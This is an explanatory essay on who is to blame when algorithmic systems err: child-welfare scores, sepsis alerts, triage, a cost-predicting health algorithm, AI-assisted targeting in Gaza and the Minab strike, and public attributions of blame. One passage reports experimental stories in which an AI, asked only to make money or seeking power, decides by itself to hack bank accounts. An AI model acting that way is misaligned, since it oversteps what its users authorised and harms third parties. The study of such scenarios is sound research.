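Concerns about racial bias led Oregon to stop using a similar algorithm and helped persuade California to abandon plans for one. Allegheny County has kept its tool but describes it in different ways. One version of its web page says the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". The Department of Human Services page in use in October 2026 says it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The developers' published account says it predicts removal. A screener who reads a score of 18 as a direct estimate of harm is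 therefore mistaken, but the county's own wording makes that mistake easy to make.

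## When a hospital alert fails a patient, is the model or the alert setting at fault?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Fast treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses, so hospitals use software to score patients for risk. Doctors can confirm sepsis more easily than a caseworker can confirm that a child was in danger at home, so errors are easier to count. But when an alert comes too late or never comes, the hospital can still blame the model, and the vendor can blame the alert setting.

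### Who decides when the alert goes off

Epic Systems, a US company whose record-keeping software many hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic supplies the formula, but the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The hospital can also decide who gets the alert, whether every ward uses the same threshold, and how long the software waits before alerting again.

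In April 2023, an 800-bed hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, set up two sepsis alerts, according to *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes*. The first was for arriving patients and used vital signs and a nurse's questionnaire, while the second was for the treating clinician and used Epic's score. A patient with a low Epic score could still set off the first alert.

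### Epic's first model at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before anyone had tested it adequately, according to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

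| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

At this setting the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, alerted on 18% of all patients and had a precision of 12%. These figures overstate its usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of the 843 septic patients it caught. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was for a septic patient whose treatment was late.

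Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that each hospital has to tune the model before relying on it and find its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. That is true of any score, and a lower alert threshold would have caught more patients. But it would not have changed the model's AUC, which was only 0.63 and does not depend on the threshold. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of the cases would have meant false alarms for about 40% of patients without sepsis.

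Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the university's researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. Across several outside tests, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

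The timing of the scores matters too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

### Telling a weak model from a bad setting

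A weak model does poorly at every setting, whereas a badly placed threshold gives up performance that the same model offers elsewhere. To tell them apart, a hospital has to look at the model's results at several thresholds and compare settings that produce different mixes of errors. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale:

**Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)**

TP is the number of true cases flagged, FP is the number of false positives, n is the number of people screened, and p_t is the threshold from the cost rule. At a threshold of 10%, for example, the formula subtracts one-ninth of a true case for every false positive.

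At the low threshold, the invented agency finds 800 true cases among 20,000 people and produces 1,520 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.076 × 1/9 = 0.0316, equivalent to finding 631 true cases with no false positives. The table gives the other results in the same form, including those for the better model, which produces half as many false positives.

| How bad a missed case is | Original model, low threshold | Original model, high threshold | Better model, low threshold | Better model, high threshold |
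|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a false positive (p_t = 10%) | 631 | 558 | 716 | 579 |
| 4 times a false positive (p_t = 20%) | 420 | 505 | 610 | 553 |

Suppose the agency runs the original model at the low threshold. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false positive, the agency is using the better of its two settings, and the whole shortfall against the better model comes from the original model. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the agency loses 85 by using the wrong setting and another 105 because the original model can't match the better one at either setting. Replacing the model first would recover all 190 without changing the threshold, so the order of the changes matters here as well.

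By the same arithmetic, the case for Michigan's alert at a score of 6 was narrow. The alert beats having none only if a missed case is at least 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed case is more than 17.4 times as bad, checking every patient would be better still.

### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

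*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran in the background. The study compared the two versions with each one's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Because both versions then miss the same share of cases, a difference in false alarms comes from the model. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, ranged from 7% to 14% across the four systems for the old version and from 13% to 26% for the new one. The new version also did better at every other threshold, so no choice of threshold could have made the old version as good.

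| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

A hospital can still get poor results from a good model by choosing the wrong setting. If Michigan copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, and whoever copied the number would be at fault.

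Michigan appears in both studies, at settings that caused false alarms for the same 17% of patients without sepsis. The old model caught 33% of cases there and the new one 60%. Precision hardly moved, from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was less common in the second study, so an administrator who tracked only precision would have concluded that the upgrade achieved nothing. The new alert is worth having at Michigan if a missed case is anywhere from about 7 to nearly 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a much wider range than before. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.)

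The newer results leave out some patients. The second version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this was 30% of cases, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%. Lowering the threshold would not help these patients, but faster laboratory results might. The study's definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss.

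By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first. The second version can't be the baseline for a patient missed in 2019, but if the first version misses a patient in 2026, the hospital has to explain why it kept that version.

### Alerts that nobody answers

In 2023 staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Alert fatigue, or ignoring alarms because so many are false, can negate most of the benefit of a model's accuracy. If staff respond to 13% of alerts, whether true or false, a model that flags 60% of cases leads to a response in about 8% of them.

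Blaming the staff would be harsh. With the second version, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital has to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. If an official lowers the alert threshold to catch more cases, the hospital may end up treating fewer patients, and the records would make this look like carelessness by ward staff.

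Sending the alert to someone else might help. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of US hospitals, used Epic's score for general deterioration to notify rapid response teams directly. In a study of 23,132 patients, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18% (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) presents this as an association, and other changes in care could have contributed. Even if the notifications caused the whole reduction, that effect came from the score and the automatic call for help together.

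### The dispute over TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Researchers studied the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18% less likely to die in hospital than the rest.

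*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but all 6,877 patients had an alert, and nobody assigned them to have one or go without. Doctors may also respond fastest to patients they already suspect of having sepsis, who might have been treated promptly without any software.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested this objection with imaginary alerts. Using two large sets of emergency records, they placed an alert at a random moment in each patient's stay. Their "study" group was 60% of the patients who already had a raised result on a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Everyone else went into a control group. In one set of records, 3.3% of the study group and 6.4% of the controls died. In the other, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The imaginary alerts could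 not have saved anyone, and the difference disappeared after an adjustment for whether the patient had a lactate result.

In *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, three of the TREWS researchers, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), replied that real clinicians do not behave like this. They found that doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of the patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and 65% of the others. For blood cultures, the figures were 70% and 51%. After adjusting for these orders and for how busy the unit was, they still found mortality 2.7 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

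The reply answers the charge of severe bias well, since the imaginary groups differed far more than the real ones. It can't rule out moderate bias, because a test order is only a rough sign of what a doctor suspected. Even a perfect estimate would measure the benefit of confirming an alert quickly, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know what would happen without it. A hospital that used the 18% figure to blame a death on a slow clinician would make a similar mistake, since some alerts go unconfirmed because the patient's condition is hard to interpret.

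Both sides have commercial interests. Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a start-up. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared Bayesian Health's device on 30 April 2026, finding it "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeated the 18% figure.

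### Trials of sepsis alerts

A stepped-wedge trial avoids the problem of who responds by switching wards from hidden to visible alerts in a random order. The largest recent one, SCREEN (2025), covered 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert, which used no machine learning, went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

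Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. After adjustment for the ward and the period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment is reasonable, because the wards switched during the COVID-19 pandemic and more of the patients with visible alerts had the virus. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so the finding depends on the statistical model being right.

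Nurses acknowledged 73% of visible alerts, far more than the 13% in the Epic example. Patients who triggered an alert were about twice as likely to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it. There were also signs of harm. With visible alerts, more patients started dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and more caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Net benefit calculated from alerts alone would not include these harms unless the hospital counted them in the weight it gives a false positive.

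A machine-learning alert showed no clear benefit in four children's emergency departments. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports that 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and fluids within an hour when staff had the tool, and 38.9% when they didn't. The tool alerted rarely and staff found it unobtrusive, so alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps doctors were already treating every child they could in time. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

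Other randomised trials have found that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but the randomised trials do not yet firmly support an effect that large.

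Given these results, a family bringing a claim would have to show that the alert failed, that a working alert would have led to earlier treatment, and that earlier treatment would have saved the patient.

### Errors at the emergency department door

Triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, has a similar tradeoff between two errors: undertriage, which gives a patient too low a priority, and overtriage, which gives one too high. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) measured both in 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, where nurses used a five-level scale with no machine learning. The nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%, a ratio of about one to nine. Of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention, nurses had placed 66% in the two most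 urgent levels.

These figures are a better baseline for triage software than perfection. A tool that undertriages 3% of patients may be no more dangerous than the nurses it advises. But if it achieves that rate by overtriaging half the patients, urgent patients will wait longer, and the first thing to check would be the cut-off between the second and third levels.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

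A hospital can have an accurate model and a sensible threshold and still pass over patients it should select, if the model predicts the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped a US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

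The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that enrolling equally sick patients at equal rates would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

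An audit that compared predicted with actual cost would have found no fault with the model. Lowering the cut-off would have admitted more Black patients, but also healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. To isolate the effect of the predicted outcome, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

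## How far do errors in AI-assisted military targeting come from the AI?

A hospital algorithm that predicts cost can pass over the sickest patients. An army that uses software to propose targets must also decide what the software should look for and how many bystanders it is willing to kill. In Gaza, the dispute is about a score the software produces and the rules for acting on it. The US military struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab that its records listed as a military site, and people disagree about whether AI contributed much to the strike.

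### The allegations about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reports that a system of that name rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

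| Decision | What the officers described |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a militant | A loose definition in training, which took in some civil defence workers |
| Threshold | Moved repeatedly |
| Accepted error rate | About 10% |
| Review | About 20 seconds per name, mainly to check that the person was a man |
| Place of attack | Often the family home |
| Permitted bystander deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and several times more than 100 for a senior commander |

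According to these accounts, the army's own data scientists trained the system, so every row describes a choice by the same institution.

The army denies most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently, and that it weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

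Several officers gave detailed accounts, but +972 had shared those accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation. The army's statement establishes that some database exists. The officers' claims about its scoring of people, its error rate and the limits commanders set are still allegations. The calculations below take the officers' figures as given.

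### What a 10% error rate would mean

The 10% figure reportedly came from a check of several hundred randomly chosen names. Intelligence staff judged that about 90% of these people were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

Ten percent of 37,000 people is 3,700. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone.

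The sample may also have come from a different list. One officer told Abraham that the numbers changed constantly with the army's threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Names added by lowering the threshold would be wrong more often than the rest. Suppose the army checked a list of 20,000 names and found 10% wrong, then added 17,000 lower-scoring names, of which 40% were wrong. The full list would contain 8,800 mistakes, or about 24%, while officers still quoted 10%.

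The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. If they accepted anyone who worked for Hamas in any role, a civil defence worker would have counted as a correct match. Police and civil defence workers are generally civilians under the laws of war, so the share of people the army could not lawfully attack may have been well above 10%.

Even if the figure of 3,700 were reliable, it would not be a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The people it did attack were also not a random sample of the list.

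At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Fifty officers sharing the list could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in about a month. Review time is a policy choice, and the army seems to have been able to allow more of it, though this would have slowed the bombing. Checking that the target is male can only catch a mistake if the person wrongly marked is a woman. One of the officers said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. If his account is accurate, it would be hard to attribute the remaining errors to his judgement.

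### Two ways to kill a civilian

If an army wrongly marks a man as a militant and kills him and his neighbour in a strike, the man dies because of the misidentification, and the neighbour dies because commanders decided that a certain number of bystander deaths was acceptable. A better model could prevent the misidentification, but it would not save people living next door to a real militant.

In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 1,000 strikes on people it has marked as junior militants. In 100 of them the target is a civilian, and each strike also kills three bystanders on average. The strikes therefore kill 3,100 civilians.

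| Change | Civilians killed | Civilians spared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,100 | 0 |
| Perfect identification, with the 100 mistaken strikes cancelled | 2,700 | 400 |
| Perfect identification, with 100 real militants attacked instead | 3,000 | 100 |
| A stricter limit that cuts bystander deaths to one per strike | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| The stricter limit, with the 100 mistaken strikes cancelled | 900 | 2,200 |

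With these numbers, the limit matters far more than the model. The benefit of perfect identification also depends on what the army does with the bombs it saves. If it attacks 100 real militants instead, their neighbours die in place of the others. (The limits that the officers described were maximums, so nobody should multiply them by the number of strikes to estimate deaths.)

The two kinds of harm overlap. If the system wrongly marked a man as a junior militant, the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 people around him. Everyone killed in his house would have died because of both the system's mistake and the army's limit.

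The estimate of how many people were in a house could also be wrong. Abraham reports that software took the number of prewar residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as holding five. That estimate would be too low if the family had stayed or taken in relatives. A strike on a building with 40 people in it could therefore pass a limit of 20. The extra deaths would come partly from the bad estimate and partly from the decision to use it without checking who was at home.

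The laws of war treat the two harms differently. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they allow an attack on a military target that kills bystanders if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A fixed allowance of bystander deaths for every junior militant fits this rule badly, because the advantage of killing one varies. So it matters legally whether the army assesses each strike individually, as it claims. The officers' accounts contradict that claim.

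### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles.

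The reported number of deaths varies:

| Source of the figure | Reported dead |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, of whom 123 were children |
| Information cited in a UN communication in July | At least 168 |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to the New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 182, of whom 168 were children |

The two UN figures come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the third from Human Rights Watch (2026), and the last from Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The number 168 appears once as a total and once as a count of children, so someone may have confused the two.

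### From "humans, not AI" to overtrust in AI

The first explanation for the strike was that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a March report cited by Human Rights Watch. The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures from 2013 showed the school and the base as one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

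Many critics nonetheless suspected AI. Albergotti (2026) responded on 18 March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They also said analysts had missed the changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

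That may be true of an AI system that someone had told to look. It doesn't establish what the software in use contributed.

Blame moved up the chain of command in July, when three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab reports that the warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the finding never reached the database.

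People had noticed too. Later that month, Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary to ask why an analyst's concerns had been ignored and why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes flaws in the DIA's databases and a delayed move between systems.

AI's role came up again in the autumn, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg found that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that the Maven Smart System included it among its recommended targets for the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven as Palantir software that combines satellite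 images, radar signals and other intelligence, and also suggests which units and weapons to use. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

The same investigation found that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian casualties shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

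These explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources were probably right that the original mistake was human. His suggestion that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets is less convincing if Maven did recommend this fixed one. But all the later accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not published its review by late October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials planned to withhold the review until after the November midterm elections.

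Other evidence may never have been collected. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. That source said a DIA review would not have determined fault by itself, but investigators could have used it as evidence.

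### Would a slower process have spared the school?

Saying that AI caused the error requires a baseline without AI. The obvious baseline is the same staff working from the same database, more slowly and without Maven.

On the reported facts, people working by hand could easily have made the same mistake. The record listed the site as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Working by hand would not have corrected the label if commanders had still bypassed the warnings.

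| Change | Would it have spared the school? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | Almost certainly, since officials remove known schools from the list | The DIA and Central Command |
| Act on the warnings about old data | Probably, if the check used recent pictures or public information | Senior commanders |
| Have specialists assess the risk to civilians | Probably | Pentagon leaders |
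| Treat Maven's recommendation with more suspicion | Only if it led someone to check another source | Central Command staff and whoever trained them |
| Stop using Maven but change nothing else | Unclear | Pentagon leaders |
| Improve Maven's recognition of objects | Probably not, since the building would have kept its old label | The developer |

The fifth row is unclear because Maven could have mattered in two ways. First, it cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Staff preparing the first day's strikes by hand might not have reached the school, though they might have struck it on the third day instead.

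Suppose 1% of the sites in a target database have become civilian. An army that can prepare 100 strikes for the first day will hit one such site on average, and an army that can prepare 1,000 will hit ten, even though the error rate per strike is the same. The slower army spares the other nine only if it never attacks them or uses the extra days to check its records.

Maven could also have affected how much staff trusted the old record. An officer who sees a Revolutionary Guard label and a recommendation from Maven to attack may treat them as independent evidence, even if both rely on that record and repeat its mistake. If this made staff less likely to ask for new pictures, Maven contributed to the strike even though it did not create the error.

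The Pentagon could test whether Maven's recommendations affect how often staff ask for a fresh check by giving comparable staff the same outdated files, with and without a recommendation, and counting their requests. Without such evidence, the case that AI played no part is weak, but the case that it was not the main cause is fairly strong, because the old record and the bypassed warnings would each matter whether or not the army used Maven.

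David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But this is weak evidence about where the error came from, because a person can approve a strike without information that would reveal the mistake.

### The case that AI makes targeting more accurate

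The best argument for these tools is that people miss things in large amounts of data. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts think an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful targets for a human to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Central Command seems to agree, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence.

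The risks of using AI to check targets differ from those of using it to propose them. A tool that checks targets can prevent a strike by finding a school that analysts missed. Its main danger is that staff will take a lack of findings as proof that the strike is safe. A tool that proposes targets can add strikes that nobody would otherwise have planned. An army could reasonably adopt tools that check targets and restrict those that propose them.

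According to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may be much better. These figures are a poor guide to Minab, because the problem there was an outdated label.

A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer dead civilians. If better software halves the share of strikes that hit civilian sites from 1% to 0.5%, but the army goes from 100 strikes to 1,000, the expected number of civilian sites hit rises from one to five. If the army would have carried out all 1,000 strikes anyway, the number falls from ten to five. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars and thinks it could prove safer overall, but also warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. Anyone who says AI makes war more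 precise should therefore say how many strikes the army would have carried out without it.

Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that people may come to rely too heavily on the machine and cut short their own review.

### Crootof's case for making the state responsible

In both cases, many people each had only part of the control. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof addresses a related problem with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. She argues that such a weapon could destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. There might then be nobody to convict, because criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind. She proposes holding the state itself responsible for serious violations of the laws of war, much as a company can owe compensation for a dangerous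 product.

The argument carries over fairly well to Lavender and Maven, even though people approved the strikes and so neither system is that kind of weapon. A US official told CNN that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The officer who approved the strike may not have known that a record was wrong, and the analyst who failed to update it may not have known that anyone would use it to plan an attack. Under Crootof's approach, the families would not have to work out how much each person or program contributed before the state owed them anything.

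One objection to making the state pay is that the people who made the worst decisions might face no consequences. Crootof proposes state responsibility as an addition to criminal law, so a government could compensate the families and still discipline a commander who ignored warnings. A government that expected to pay again for the next mistake would also have a reason to find out what went wrong. That incentive may be weak for a rich country at war, since compensation would cost far less than the campaign.

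As Human Rights Watch points out, the laws of war require Central Command to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. That duty applies whether the target came from an analyst or from Maven. It makes the bypassed warnings especially important, because they suggest that commanders could have checked further but chose speed instead.

State responsibility for violations would help bystanders in Gaza much less. If a strike kills a militant and 15 of his neighbours, and a court finds the strike proportionate, there has been no violation and the state owes the neighbours' families nothing under this scheme. Neither a perfectly accurate targeting system nor a complete record of who approved the strike would change that.

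## Whom do the public and the courts hold responsible?

The person who approved a harmful decision is usually easy to name, while the people who set the threshold may have left years ago. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Her term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

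One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying by hand. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at manual flying and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment. An operator in a moral crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault and still get too much of the blame.

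Elish's case histories show that this can happen, but not how often.

### Blame in a story about a bank robbery

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. Average blame in the second and third experiments was as follows:

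| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to hack bank accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks for money | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to hack bank accounts, and they do | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and they decide to hack | 94 | 25 |

People blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime. But they treated humans more harshly than AIs for the same act, giving 87 to a person who hacked on instructions and 47 to an AI that did so.

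The fourth story is the closest to decision support, because the machine recommends and the human acts. It is still a poor test of Elish's idea, because the person knowingly committed a crime and could have refused, so a high rating may be fair. A better experiment would describe an operator who approves a wrong flag, vary the time they had to check it (20 seconds or 20 minutes), and test whether blame falls when the operator had less control. It could also vary who set the threshold, which none of these stories mentions.

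The last two experiments suggest that the blame a person receives depends on which other parties are described. In one, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but the user's fell, especially when the user had only asked for money. In the other, they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The blame assigned to a user who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same and participants could give every party 100. Shapley shares also change with the number of parties an analyst counts. A news report that names the officer but omits the vendor and the police chiefs may well increase the blame on the officer.

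People also have trouble working out which part of a system failed. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack, and they allocated five aircraft once a minute for up to seven minutes. Results depended mostly on when players defended, but after a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy.

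Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong part of the process. That is plausible, but they inferred it from changes in play and did not ask players whom they blamed. Some players may have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, which was sensible even if it did not help much. Institutions face the same difficulty when a harm emerges months after a decision, and they may retrain the operators because that is the easiest change to make.

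### Who pays when several parties are at fault

Courts also start from the but-for test, under which several parties can each be a cause of the whole harm. They then need other rules to decide who pays. The main ones in the United States, where details vary by state, are:

- **Comparative fault.** The jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, including the injured person if they were careless too.
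- **Several liability.** Each defendant pays only its own percentage.
- **Joint and several liability.** The injured person can collect everything from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them.
- **Product liability.** A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings, and the defect caused the harm. A user who handles a sound product carelessly is liable for negligence instead.

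The jury sets each party's percentage of responsibility by judgement rather than by formula, considering both how badly the party behaved and how much it contributed to the harm.

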